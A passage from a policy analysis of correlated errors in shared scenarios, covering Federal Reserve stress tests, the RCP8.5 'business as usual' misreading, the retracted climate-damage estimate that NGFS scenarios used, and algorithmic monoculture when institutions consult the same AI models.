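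Comparing pairs of tested banks within a single country could test the first explanation, because those banks have the same national figures. If they converged while banks in different countries did not, the separate national figures would probably be part of the reason.

If differences between the models explain the results, a shared scoring method may do more than a shared scenario to make plans alike. That would be somewhat reassuring about GO-Science's AI scenarios, because every department gets the same five, but no common model turns them into a score and no department loses money for planning differently.

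### Capital gains, and a joint failure nobody has measured

The strongest argument for the tests is that banks now have far more capital. In the first test, in 2009, the Fed and other regulators examined 19 large financial institutions and told ten to raise a total of $75 billion. Nine raised their share privately within six months. Large banks' capital ratios have since more than doubled, from about 5% to 12% or more, and Barr says the tests contributed directly to this increase. Cook (2026) adds in *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* that annual tests have let supervisors warn banks about weaknesses well before they become serious.

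Extra capital can outweigh the harm from similarity. In the invented system of three similar banks, a 20% loss on factory loans costs each bank 10% of its loans. All three fail if their capital is worth 8% of their loans, but survive if it is worth 12%. If the three banks were specialists with 12% capital, each loss in the table would still cause one of them to fail. But a 25% loss on factory loans would cost each similar bank 12.5% of its loans, and all three would fail even with 12% capital.

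The tests may also make a crisis less likely to build up. Bräuning and Fillat note that banks whose loans are most sensitive to a recession have to restrain their lending during a boom, so they should enter the next recession in better shape.

The US evidence therefore supports the claim that a shared scenario can make banks' plans more alike, but it does not show whether those plans then fail together. The 2025 paper found that banks' contributions to systemic risk had increased, which is evidence of greater vulnerability but does not measure how many banks failed because the scenario left something out.

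The stress test does not fill this gap. Barr (2025) points out in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that it ignores the extra damage banks would do to one another if several got into trouble at once. In the June 2026 test, large banks lost more than $708 billion (Federal Reserve, 2026), yet their combined capital ratio fell by only 1.6 percentage points. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that this was the smallest fall since the Fed reformed the test in 2020.

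A small fall could mean that banks had become safer, that the test had become easier, or both. Barr had described the proposed 2026 scenario as mild by past standards. In Barr (2026), *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, he objected that changes to the models had also made the test less severe.

### The fight over publishing the models

For most of the test's history, the Fed described its models in general terms but did not publish them in full. Banks complained that they could not predict their requirements, which sometimes changed sharply from year to year. In December 2024 the Fed promised to disclose more, and banking groups sued it the same month.

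On 24 October 2025, the Fed proposed to publish its models and scenarios every year and invite comments on the scenarios and any important change to the models. To make time for comments, it would test banks' assets as of 30 September instead of 31 December, according to a Federal Reserve (2025) staff memo.

Barr voted against the proposal and gave ten reasons, two of which concern correlated error. He thought banks would put less effort into their own risk management and focus on the Fed's models and a limited range of scenarios. A "model monoculture" might develop and make growing risks harder to see. He also expected banks to crowd into assets that the Fed's models treated leniently.

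Barr's warning about predictable tests has a precedent in the stress tests the government ran on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant mortgage companies, before the 2008 crisis. Barr says those tests became formulaic and missed the growing danger.

Bowman (2025), the Fed's vice chair for supervision, supported publishing the models, arguing that secrecy made it harder for banks to plan and could leave their capital requirements out of line with their actual risks. Waller (2025) argued that publication would make the process fairer and that public comment would improve the models. Miran (2025) added that the test had never faced the scrutiny that publication would bring. None of the three responded directly to the warning about a monoculture.

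The banks that Bräuning and Fillat studied converged even though the Fed's models were secret. They could see which banks did well and move towards those banks' portfolios. Publishing the models might even reduce this copying, because a bank that can run them itself can look for an improvement that suits its own business. But it would also show every bank exactly where the models underestimate risk, and many might exploit the same mistake. According to Barr, the proposal acknowledged that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate by how much.

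If lenders to biotechnology firms used public comment to show that the Fed had overestimated their losses, the Fed could correct the kind of mistake that drives convergence in Rhee and Dogra's model. Banks have little reason to report underestimates. Barr expects them to object only to what raises their capital requirements, which would gradually weaken the test. He calculated that three of the proposed model changes would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed said in its proposal that changes to a separate model of banks' income would largely offset this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last.

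In February 2026 the Fed adopted scenarios for that year's test and kept existing buffers in place until 2027, so the June results did not change any bank's requirement (Federal Reserve, 2026). Barr dissented again because he wanted buffers that reflected banks' latest risks. On 29 September the governors approved the reforms by six votes to one, with Barr again the only opponent (Federal Reserve voting record, 2026).

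*美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article by 鲍 on a Chinese financial news site, describes the two final rules. One requires the yearly publication and comments. It also applies two different market shocks each year to banks with large trading businesses and counts whichever causes the larger loss. Starting in 2028, the other rule bases each bank's buffer on the average of its last two results. The Fed expects the changes to make requirements about 50% less volatile without materially changing their overall level.

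Simple arithmetic shows why averaging could have an effect of about that size. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be a bank's results in three successive years. Under the old rule, its requirement in the third year changes by x₃ − x₂. Under the new one, it changes by

(x₃ + x₂)/2 − (x₂ + x₁)/2 = (x₃ − x₁)/2

If the results are equally variable and unrelated from year to year, the typical change is half as large.

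Senator Elizabeth Warren, quoted by Banking Dive, objected to the averaging plan because "certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide." Averaging will reduce banks' dependence on a single shared scenario, since each buffer will depend on two scenarios instead of one. The benefit will be small if the Fed writes much the same recession every year.

It is too early to know whether the reforms will make banks more alike. Researchers could find out by repeating Bräuning and Fillat's comparison with loan data from before and after the models were published. They could also check whether banks move into assets for which the published models project lower losses than the banks' own models do.

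### Several scenarios, or a different one for each bank

Barr's alternative, set out a month before the October proposal, was to stop using the test to set capital requirements. Most banks would have a fixed buffer of 2.5%, and those with large trading businesses would need more. The Fed could then keep its models private and test banks against several scenarios. It has already run some scenarios that did not count toward requirements, including one in which prices rise quickly during a recession and another in which large firms outside the banking system fail.

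Under this plan, a bank could no longer lower its capital requirement by holding assets that did well in one scenario. But Barr concedes that the requirement would also depend less on the bank's particular risks, and he would let the Fed set individual requirements in exceptional cases. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued the Fed, replied that the plan was poor policy and inconsistent with the law and with the Fed's commitments to a court. Banks might still converge on similar assets under fixed buffers, because they would all calculate their capital ratios with the same official risk weights and might all favour assets with low weights.

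Using several scenarios to set requirements would make shared weaknesses harder to miss. If one scenario hits office loans and another hits factory loans, a bank cannot lower its requirement just by swapping one kind for the other. Banks might still all converge on the mix of loans that does best across the published scenarios. That mix would probably be safer, but every bank holding it would have the same weaknesses.

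Banks would have less reason to converge if they wrote their own scenarios. A bank that lends heavily to farms could test itself against a drought, and one that depends on a few large customers could test the effect of losing them. But a bank has a reason to write a mild scenario if a severe one would cost it money. Such tests are therefore more useful for informing supervisors' questions than for setting capital requirements by formula. Before 2020, the Fed could object to a bank's capital plan if it found the bank's own planning weak. It then dropped this power, partly because banks called its judgments subjective.

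*FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* reports that Governor Lisa Cook, who voted for the reforms, also accepts that banks may adjust their balance sheets to suit published scenarios. She recommends that the Fed run exploratory scenarios alongside the official one.

A reverse stress test works backwards from failure. The bank assumes that its capital has run out, then looks for events that could have caused this. Robust decision making uses much the same idea when planners search for the futures that would break a plan. With capital worth 8% of its loans, each bank in the earlier example would fail if a single kind of loan lost this much:

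| | Factory loans | Farm loans | Office loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory specialist | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Farm specialist | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| Office specialist | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Each of the three similar banks | 16% | 27% | 40% |

Each of the similar banks would learn from its own test that factory loans are its main weakness and that it is sturdier than a specialist. It would not learn that the other two banks have the same weakness. A supervisor who collected all three tests would see the shared weakness, and could work out how many banks would fail after a 16% loss on factory loans. Supervisors could repeat the comparison every year to see whether that number was rising.

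The results would depend on the banks' own models, which might share a mistake about how factory loans behave in a recession. Banks could also choose far-fetched disasters, such as a meteorite strike, to suggest that nothing plausible could make them fail. To prevent that, the supervisor could ask each bank for the mildest set of events that would use up its capital, and have other banks run the same events through their own models.

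## Climate scenarios used by scientists and central banks

Banks that prepare for the same Federal Reserve recession scenario may become more alike even if the scenario is sound. In climate research, by contrast, the shared scenarios involved errors. Many researchers and officials misread a high-end scenario as a forecast, and a network of central banks introduced a mistake into its scenarios by copying an estimate of climate damage from a paper that its authors later retracted. There is good evidence that both errors spread widely, but much less evidence that they changed anyone's plans.

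### How a high-end scenario became "business as usual"

Climate modellers need to know how much greenhouse gas people will emit, so specialists in energy and economics write emissions scenarios for them. Large climate models take so much computing power that modelling groups around the world share a handful of these scenarios. For the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, these groups used four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), ranging from RCP2.6 to RCP8.5. The number in each name is the pathway's radiative forcing in 2100 in watts per square metre, a measure of how much extra heat greenhouse gases and other factors trap.

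In *RCP 8.5* (2011), Riahi, Rao and colleagues described a world with high population growth, slow income growth, modest technological progress and no climate policy. By 2100, that world burns about 6.5 times as much coal as the real world did in the late 2010s. In *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* (2019), Hausfather explains that the scenario's designers chose it as a high-end case. Around 90% of the no-policy scenarios published at the time had lower forcing.

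That does not mean there was a 10% chance of something worse. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* points out that those scenarios were not designed to be equally likely. If ten teams each publish a scenario about a coal boom because a funder asked for one, coal booms become more common in the literature without becoming more likely.

Many people nevertheless came to call RCP8.5 "business as usual", the path the world would follow if governments did nothing more about climate change. It was the only one of the four pathways without climate policy, so it was the obvious choice for anyone who wanted to show the effects of inaction. Riahi and colleagues had also described it as "a high-emission business as usual scenario". They meant that it was at the high end of the no-policy range, but readers remembered only "business as usual".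 Riahi later told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer.

The IPCC debated a related risk in the late 1990s, when it was deciding whether to attach probabilities to an earlier set of scenarios. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued that users needed probabilities and would otherwise have to work them out for themselves. Others replied that nobody could estimate the odds of a future a century away, and the IPCC left the probabilities out. Both sides had a point, but the history of RCP8.5 supports Schneider's warning, which also applies to the AI scenario sets that governments publish without probabilities.

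In *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, Pielke and Ritchie (2021) used Google Scholar to count almost 7,200 papers that used RCP8.5 between the start of 2020 and mid-June 2021, or about 95 a week. Nearly 1,500 used its successor, SSP5-8.5. These counts do not show what share of climate research relied on RCP8.5, and they include papers that correctly described it as a high-end case.

### When the label causes an error

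Whether the label matters depends on the user's question. An engineer who tests a sea wall against RCP8.5 wants to know whether the wall would survive a severe future, and the answer is useful even if that future is unlikely.

An official weighing the costs and benefits of a climate policy needs a realistic baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that climate damage would cost a country $10 billion a year under RCP8.5, $6 billion under a middling no-policy scenario and $3 billion with the policy. The policy saves $7 billion a year compared with RCP8.5, but only $3 billion compared with the middling scenario. If it costs $5 billion a year, it is worthwhile only against the RCP8.5 baseline. Every official who uses that baseline will overstate the benefit, so their errors will be correlated. The designers of the RCPs had warned against using RCP8.5 as the baseline, because the four pathways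 rested on different assumptions about population, the economy and technology.

Pielke and Ritchie found a second problem, which a lower baseline would only partly solve. They argue that the RCPs and their successors, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), share an assumption that coal will be the most desirable fuel for most of the century. Even in the greenest SSP baseline, coal use stays above its approximate 2021 level until after 2080. They trace the assumption to flawed 1980s reports of almost unlimited cheap coal in China and Siberia, and call it a "single point of failure". A researcher who compared several of these scenarios would see a wide range of emissions and might not notice that they all depend on the same assumption about coal.

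The misreading also appeared in the US government's Fourth National Climate Assessment, which gave prominence to the claim that emissions were tracking RCP8.5. Pielke and Ritchie add that the US government based its social cost of carbon (the dollar value of the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide) on IPCC scenarios, and that companies sold forecasts based on RCP8.5 to businesses and governments. None of this shows how many decisions a lower baseline would have changed.

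### The critique and the defence

In a January 2020 commentary in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked people to stop presenting the worst-case scenario, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome. They wrote that the world it describes "becomes increasingly implausible with every passing year". A brief from PCIC (2021), a Canadian climate research centre, notes that their argument was largely about emissions and left open how strongly the climate would respond to them.

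The main defence came that August, when *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) found that the pathway's total emissions were within 1% of the historical total, and that it was the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. The same researchers argue in Woodwell Climate's *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk* that shorter horizons matter more for most decisions. That is a reasonable case for using RCP8.5 to plan a road that will last until 2050. But the match with past emissions is weak evidence about 2100. As Peters told Hausfather, every scenario looks on track in its early years because they all start from the same point.

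Another defence of RCP8.5 is that high forcing could occur with less coal. Thawing permafrost, for example, could release greenhouse gases that the emissions scenarios leave out. When researchers used climate models to calculate how much carbon dioxide from RCP8.5's emissions would stay in the air, forcing in 2100 averaged about 8.75 watts per square metre. Detlef van Vuuren, who helped design the RCPs, accepts that RCP8.5 was never the most likely no-policy future but thinks researchers still need a high-end scenario.

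Experts also disagreed about how unlikely such high emissions were. Hausfather cites a survey in which energy experts gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance of occurring without climate policy, and a study co-authored by the economist William Nordhaus that put the chance of exceeding it at 35%.

Some scientists thought the argument about the label missed the point. In *BAU wow wow*, the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2020) did not object to dropping "business as usual" but called the change "not very substantive". In *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, Mann (2020) complained that a *Wall Street Journal* article dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied on an earlier piece by Hausfather. If opponents of climate policy are likely to exploit a correction, scientists may be slower to make one. Pielke and Ritchie, who stress that climate change is real and dangerous,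 note that these opponents were already using RCP8.5 to attack climate science as a whole.

### The executive order and the new scenarios

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order that criticises federal agencies for using RCP8.5. The order calls the scenario's assumptions highly unlikely and says its assumed coal use exceeds estimates of recoverable reserves. It tells agencies to be open about how likely their scenarios are, and to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" ones only where the law requires it or they are otherwise pertinent.

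The first instruction would prevent the misreading, but the second could do harm if agencies apply it broadly, because a stress test needs an unlikely scenario. An agency that stopped testing dams against severe floods would replace one shared error with another. The word "pertinent" allows agencies to keep such tests, but a cautious official may drop them anyway.

Climate scientists published their own replacement in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026), the design for the next round of shared simulations, on 7 April 2026. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, compares the new set with the SSPs:

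| | SSPs | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Warming by 2100, from lowest to highest | 1.5°C to 4.7°C | 1.6°C to 3.3°C |
| Starting point | Includes futures with no climate policy | Current policies continue, strengthen or weaken |
| Names | Refer to radiative forcing | Refer to emissions, such as "medium" or "high" |

The "medium" scenario, which resembles current policy, reaches 2.9°C in 2100. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives 2.7°C for current policies, so a reader who mistakes this scenario for a forecast will make a much smaller error. Part of the change reflects events since 2011. Solar and wind power became cheaper faster than most people expected, and governments adopted climate policies, so RCP8.5 was more plausible when it was written than it is now.

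In the new set, every scenario that limits warming relies heavily on removing carbon dioxide from the air, with between 655 billion and 2,360 billion tonnes removed by 2150. If removal proves too expensive, all of these scenarios will be wrong in the same direction, as the earlier ones were about coal. The highest scenario is also lower than before, which could mislead planners. Even the medium scenario has a one-in-four chance of more than 4°C of warming by 2150, so a port authority building for the next century should not treat 3.3°C as the worst case.

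### The damage estimate that central banks copied

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and supervisors, publishes climate scenarios that its members and commercial banks use to test for financial losses. NGFS (2024) released the fifth version, Phase V, on 5 November 2024. The main change was a new damage function.

A damage function converts a change in climate into a change in economic output. Researchers compare past weather with past growth, estimate how much a hot or wet year reduces growth, and apply the result to the weather that climate models project. The loss is relative to what the economy would have produced without climate change. If output would have doubled from 100 to 200, a 19% loss means it reaches 162, which is still well above where it started.

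The damage function in the previous version used only average temperature. NGFS took the new function from a 2024 paper by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. The new function also included swings in temperature, yearly rainfall, the number of wet days and extreme daily rain, and it allowed the damage from a bad year to last for some time.

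How long the damage lasts makes a large difference. Suppose the weather knocks 1% off output every year for 25 years:

| How long each year's damage lasts | Total loss in year 25 |
|---|---|
| One year | 1% |
| Ten years | 9.6% |
| For ever | 22% |

The new function was between the extremes. The think tank Carbon Tracker reports in *New NGFS scenarios represent progress on climate risk implications for financial institutions* that Phase V put losses at 15% of world output by 2050 and 30% by 2100, three times the earlier NGFS figures.

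### How one country changed the result for the world

The paper projected that climate change would reduce world output by 62% by 2100, about three times as much as similar earlier studies had projected. Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang found anomalies in its economic data for Uzbekistan. According to Retraction Watch (2025), removing that country brought the estimate close to earlier ones, which implies a loss of roughly 20%.

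One country can matter this much because researchers use all the data to estimate a single relationship between weather and growth. An invented example with four countries shows how:

| Country | Temperature compared with normal | Growth compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1°C cooler | 1 point higher |
| B | Normal | Normal |
| C | 1°C warmer | 1 point lower |
| D, correct figure | 2°C warmer | 2 points lower |
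| D, faulty figure | 2°C warmer | 12 points lower |

The line that best fits the data falls by 1 point of growth per degree with the correct figure for D, and by 4 points with the faulty one. A researcher who applies the steeper slope to a hotter future will predict four times the loss in every country, including the three whose records are correct. Kotz and colleagues used far more data, so a faulty record had to be very unusual to have such an effect.

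The other critic, Christof Schötz, argued that the paper greatly understated its uncertainty. Neighbouring regions tend to have good and bad years together, so they provide fewer independent observations than there are regions. If a study covered 1,000 regions with an average correlation of only 0.02, they would be equivalent to about 48 independent regions under the formula for the effective number. Schötz concluded that the paper's results were not statistically significant once he allowed for this correlation.

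Kotz and colleagues accepted most of the criticism, corrected the data and changed their method. Their estimate of the income loss by 2049 fell only from 19% to 17%, and the range of uncertainty widened. The critics had found a much larger change, but they looked at 2100 and removed Uzbekistan, while Kotz and colleagues looked at 2049 and changed the method as well as the data. Schötz was not satisfied, because the revision still ignored correlations between distant regions with closely linked economies. Kotz and colleagues replied that the correlations weakened with distance.

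### Who used the estimate, and what they did next

Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* lists authorities that have used NGFS scenarios in stress tests, including the Bank of England, the European Central Bank, the Bank of Canada and the Bank of Japan. They all used earlier versions, so the list shows how far an NGFS error could spread, but not that this error did. The clearest sign that the new estimate reached commercial banks is ABN AMRO's *New NGFS scenarios*, in which the Dutch bank's economists explained the new damage function.

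When the first critique appeared, in August 2025, the authors posted a revised analysis the same day. The NGFS told users that month about the criticism and said that the revision had "limited impacts on results", although nobody had yet peer-reviewed it. On 3 December the authors retracted the paper, acknowledging that the changes were too large for a correction. NGFS (2025) published a statement the same day that:

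- told users to take the retraction into account when they interpreted Phase V;
- identified the affected results, which were those that included long-term physical damage from the paper;
- said that results about the shift to clean energy alone were mostly unaffected, as were its short-term scenarios;
- promised a new method in the next version, due at the end of 2026, and advice from a new independent scientific committee.

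The NGFS also reminded banks that they remained responsible for their own risk management. It did not say which members had used the estimate or whether any had changed a decision because of it. If banks did rely on it, they would probably all have lent less to the same hot or flood-prone regions. It is unclear whether that would have been a mistake. The NGFS says its damage estimates omit sea-level rise and possible tipping points, which would make the losses larger, and future adaptation, which would make them smaller. *Climate economics isn't broken*, from the EDHEC Climate Institute, a French research institute, argues that doubts about the right damage figure do not remove the threat.

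### Does a public source correct itself?

Publishing a shared source lets outsiders find mistakes in it and lets a correction reach every user at once. The NGFS case partly confirms these advantages. Bearpark and colleagues found the fault, and the NGFS could warn all its members with a single notice. If 20 banks had each bought a private damage estimate, a mistake in one estimate would have affected fewer people, but outsiders would probably never have seen it.

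The dates show how long this took:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 April 2024 | *Nature* publishes the paper |
| 5 November 2024 | The NGFS releases scenarios that use it |
| 6 August 2025 | The first critique appears |
| 3 December 2025 | The authors retract the paper, and the NGFS alerts users |
| End of 2026 | The NGFS plans to publish replacement scenarios |

The NGFS added the estimate to its scenarios less than seven months after the journal published it. The first critique appeared nine months later, and the retraction came four months after that. News of the retraction reached users within a day, but they would have to wait about another year for new scenarios. By late October 2026, the NGFS had not listed a replacement among its latest publications.

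Critics may have found the problem well before they could publish it. Pielke (2025), in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*, says that *Nature* first learned of the flaws more than 18 months before the retraction. If so, the journal knew before the NGFS released Phase V, and a public note then might have stopped the error from spreading to central banks.

A large audience also does not guarantee that anyone checks. Suppose each of the 147 NGFS members has an independent 2% chance of examining the damage function closely enough to find a fault. The chance that at least one does so is

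1 − 0.98¹⁴⁷ = 95%

If every member assumes that *Nature* or another central bank has checked, and each member's chance falls to 0.1%, the combined chance falls to about 14%. PreventionWeb's *Newly published climate scenarios for the financial system* notes that scientists at the Potsdam Institute, where the paper's authors worked, also helped build the Phase V scenarios. They knew the method well but were less independent than an outside reviewer.

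RCP8.5 was much harder to correct, even though its public documentation had described it as a high-end scenario since 2011. Hausfather and Peters published their commentary more than eight years later, researchers wrote thousands more papers with RCP8.5 over the next year and a half, and the replacement scenarios took another six years. The problem was a phrase that thousands of people had learned to use, which could not be retracted the way a journal retracts a paper with a faulty number. The scenario was also still useful for some purposes, so there was no reason to withdraw it altogether.

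Shared climate scenarios have large benefits too. O'Neill and Carter report in *Achievements and needs for the climate change scenario framework* that researchers had used the SSPs in more than 1,370 analyses. If one team studies floods in Bangladesh and another studies harvests in Kenya under the same scenario, a third can combine their results. IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, said in 2020 that this common framework made it possible to estimate the joint effects of social and climate change. It also warned researchers to take more care in combining RCP8.5 with other assumptions and in describing the results.

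The NGFS could keep most of these benefits and still reduce the damage from a faulty source by publishing results from at least two damage functions. A bank that saw losses of 5% with the old function and 15% with the new one would know that the answer depended heavily on the method, and could test its plans against both. If the authors of one function retracted it, the bank would still have the other. (The two would not be fully independent, because Wenz co-authored both.)

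### How many independent climate models there are

Climate scientists have thought harder than most about how to count overlapping sources. Dozens of climate models exist, but the teams that build them borrow code from one another. Norway's NorESM, for example, is largely adapted from an American model, and Australia's ACCESS uses an atmosphere component from the UK Met Office. If the Met Office's treatment of clouds is wrong, ACCESS's projections may be wrong in the same way.

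Researchers measure the overlap between climate models in two main ways. The first is to trace the history of the code and record which models share an atmosphere, ocean or land component. The second is to map where each model is too warm, too wet or too cold compared with observations, then calculate how closely the maps match. Models with related code often have similar maps. The second method can also detect similarities that the code's history doesn't show, such as those between models whose teams wrote separate code from the same textbook.

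In 2011, Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler used the errors of 24 climate models to estimate that they were equivalent to between 7.5 and 9 independent models, depending on the method. If the errors of every pair of models were equally correlated, a correlation of only about 0.09 would make 24 models equivalent to 8 independent ones.

The simplest way to allow for this is to give each institute one vote, however many models it submits. Reto Knutti and colleagues proposed a finer method in 2017. Let Dᵢ be the distance between model i's results and observations, and Sᵢⱼ the distance between the results of models i and j. Two constants, σ_D and σ_S, determine how quickly a model loses weight for being inaccurate and how close two models must be to count as near-copies. The weight of model i is then proportional to

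exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / [1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²)]

where the sum covers all the other models. The top of the fraction rewards accuracy, and the bottom is roughly the number of near-copies, including the model itself.

In an example with three equally accurate models, A and B are identical and project 4°C of warming, while C is very different and projects 2.5°C. The denominator is 2 for A and B and 1 for C, so A and B each get a quarter of the weight and C gets half. The simple average is 3.5°C, and the weighted average is 3.25°C.

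Lukas Brunner and colleagues applied such weights to 33 models in 2020. For the highest-emissions scenario, the average projected warming by the end of the century, compared with 1995–2014, fell from 4.1°C to 3.7°C. The average fell mainly because several models that projected the most warming simulated past climate poorly, so the result shows the value of checking accuracy more than the effect of removing duplicates.

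Weighting for independence can also go wrong. If two models agree because both are right, the formula still reduces their weights. The weights also depend on σ_S, which someone has to choose. Comparing models with one another cannot reveal a mistake they all share, so researchers still need observations.

Research teams submitted 2,304 global emissions scenarios for the IPCC's sixth assessment, and 1,202 passed its checks and received a temperature estimate. *Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings* examines how much individual models and studies affected the IPCC's conclusions. This matters because one team can run its model hundreds of times. If three models supplied 50%, 30% and 20% of a thousand scenarios, the collection would be only as diverse as one drawn equally from 2.6 models (1 divided by the sum of the squared shares).

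Users of AI scenarios could start with the family-tree method, which needs no data on past accuracy. A department could list the measurements, papers and experts behind each scenario, and count two scenarios that rest on the same METR chart as closer to one scenario than two. If somebody later found a mistake in a source, the department could use the list to see immediately which of its plans to check.

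## AI models as a forecaster that many institutions share

A department can list the papers and experts behind its scenarios but overlook a source it shares with other institutions, the AI model that helped its staff write them. Suppose a health ministry, an insurer and a city council each write their own scenarios for 2032. Staff at all three ask the same chatbot which trends matter, how likely they are and what could go wrong. They never see one another's work, but all three may leave out the same possibility because the chatbot did not mention it. Using chatbots from different companies may not help much if their models tend to make the same mistakes.

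Most of the theory about this problem, algorithmic monoculture, comes from research on hiring.

### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

A shared algorithm can fail all its users at once when conditions change. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can also do harm in normal times. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own staff or buy an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every buyer the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

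They proved that the algorithm can be good enough for each firm to want it whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it. The proof needs two conditions:

1. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on a list is better, on average, than the second name on it. The firm that hires second therefore gains from a fresh ranking.
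2. The firm that hires second does better if the other firm ranks less accurately, because a good candidate is more likely to be left.

In an invented example with three candidates, suppose the firms care only about getting the best one. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking 2 times less likely if staff produce it, and 2.2 times less likely if the algorithm does. Staff then put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. A firm's chance of hiring the best candidate is:

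| | Other firm uses its staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 44.2% | 43.1% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.3% | 43.8% |

In either column, the firm does better with the algorithm. But if both firms use it, each has a 43.8% chance of hiring the best candidate, compared with 44.2% if both rely on their staff. With the algorithm, both firms miss her whenever it ranks her last, which happens 12.4% of the time. With separate staff, both miss her only if the first firm picks someone else and the second firm's staff independently make a similar mistake, which happens 11.6% of the time.

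The loss from sharing an algorithm is small and occurs only in a narrow range. If the algorithm put the best candidate first more than about 62% of the time, both firms would gain by sharing it. Below about 59%, a firm whose rival used the algorithm would prefer to rely on its own staff. Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples include losses of about 4% and 0.2%. They also found that sharing makes no difference under one standard model of ranking.

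### What carries over to planning

Two firms in the hiring example cannot hire the same person, but two health departments can adopt the same vaccination plan. Suppose ten departments each choose one of three plans, and the algorithm and staff are as accurate as in the hiring example. An average of 6.0 departments choose the best plan if they share the algorithm, compared with 5.7 if they rely on their own staff, so sharing is better on this measure.

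The disadvantage is joint failure, as with the ten plans that rested on one error. All ten departments miss the best plan 40% of the time with the algorithm, but only about 0.02% of the time with fully independent staff. (Real staff read the same reports, so their figure would be much higher.)

The hiring model fits planning better when plans need the same scarce resource. If five cities all follow a chatbot's advice to recruit the same few AI engineers, four of them will need a second choice and could use a fresh opinion. The model also assumes that each institution picks the tool that works best for itself and that nobody is responsible for keeping a variety of tools in use. That assumption applies to planning whether or not institutions compete.

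### A defence of monoculture

Raghavan later co-wrote a partial defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). The paper considers three kinds of objection and concludes that monoculture is less of a problem than critics suppose.

Critics most often object that a shared algorithm may shut the same people out everywhere. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) calls such an algorithm a severe "bottleneck" because it strictly controls a large share of people's opportunities. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one. If three candidates compete for two jobs and nothing is known about the algorithms, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left out, whether or not the firms share an algorithm. They admit that the reply fails where nothing limits how often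 people make the same choice. For example, every film jury could give its prize to the same actor. Scenario planning is more like film prizes than hiring, since every department can ignore the same future.

Other objections are that a single algorithm might give applicants fewer ways to improve their chances, or give them one target to game. Hedden and Raghavan think these effects can count for or against a single algorithm. Separate algorithms favour people who have the resources to send many applications, and an applicant can still game one firm's algorithm. In planning, the gaming objection matters most when an institution gains by doing well in the official scenario, as American banks do.

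The third kind of objection is about information. Hedden and Raghavan accept that several independent algorithms can together know more than one, but give three reasons why the advantage may be limited:

- Separate judges, human or artificial, already make some of the same errors.
- A firm that would profit from new information can go and find it, which limits how bad a shared algorithm can get.
- A shared algorithm can combine the separate ones. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms hired the best people when they shared an average of all their separate estimates. Separate algorithms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst.

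Hedden and Raghavan find a related objection the most compelling. If everyone follows one ranking, nobody tries the options it underrates, so nobody discovers the mistake. They modelled people who repeatedly choose between two options and always take the one with the better record so far. When everyone shares one record, an early run of bad luck can make them all abandon the better option. Groups with separate records are more likely to find out which option is better. They note that, in practice, large online platforms experiment on purpose, and users' varied tastes also produce some exploration.

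This objection applies especially to planning. Firms cannot all hire the same person, so some have to try other candidates. But every region could fund the same retraining course on an AI model's advice, and they would then never learn whether apprenticeships work better.

Combining many separate judgments would reduce the problem, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that collecting them is always practical. If departments stop forecasting for themselves because a chatbot is quicker, they will have few separate judgments to combine.

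### Why a correlation of 0.77 may not show shared bias

The more similar AI models' mistakes are, the more variety institutions lose by consulting them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events. The questions came from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and the outcomes were already known. All three models are much weaker than the models of late 2026.

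Spiro defined a model's error as the probability it gave minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Across pairs of models, the errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro concluded that the three models function as "a single oracle with noise".

That does not follow, because every model's error on a question contains the same outcome. Suppose each event has a 30% chance, and every forecaster gives that figure plus some random noise of their own, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The forecasters share no bias at all. But whenever an event happens, nearly all of them turn out far too low, and whenever it does not, most turn out too high. The correlation between two forecasters' errors is

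Variance of the outcome / (variance of the outcome + variance of the noise) = 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.04) = 0.84

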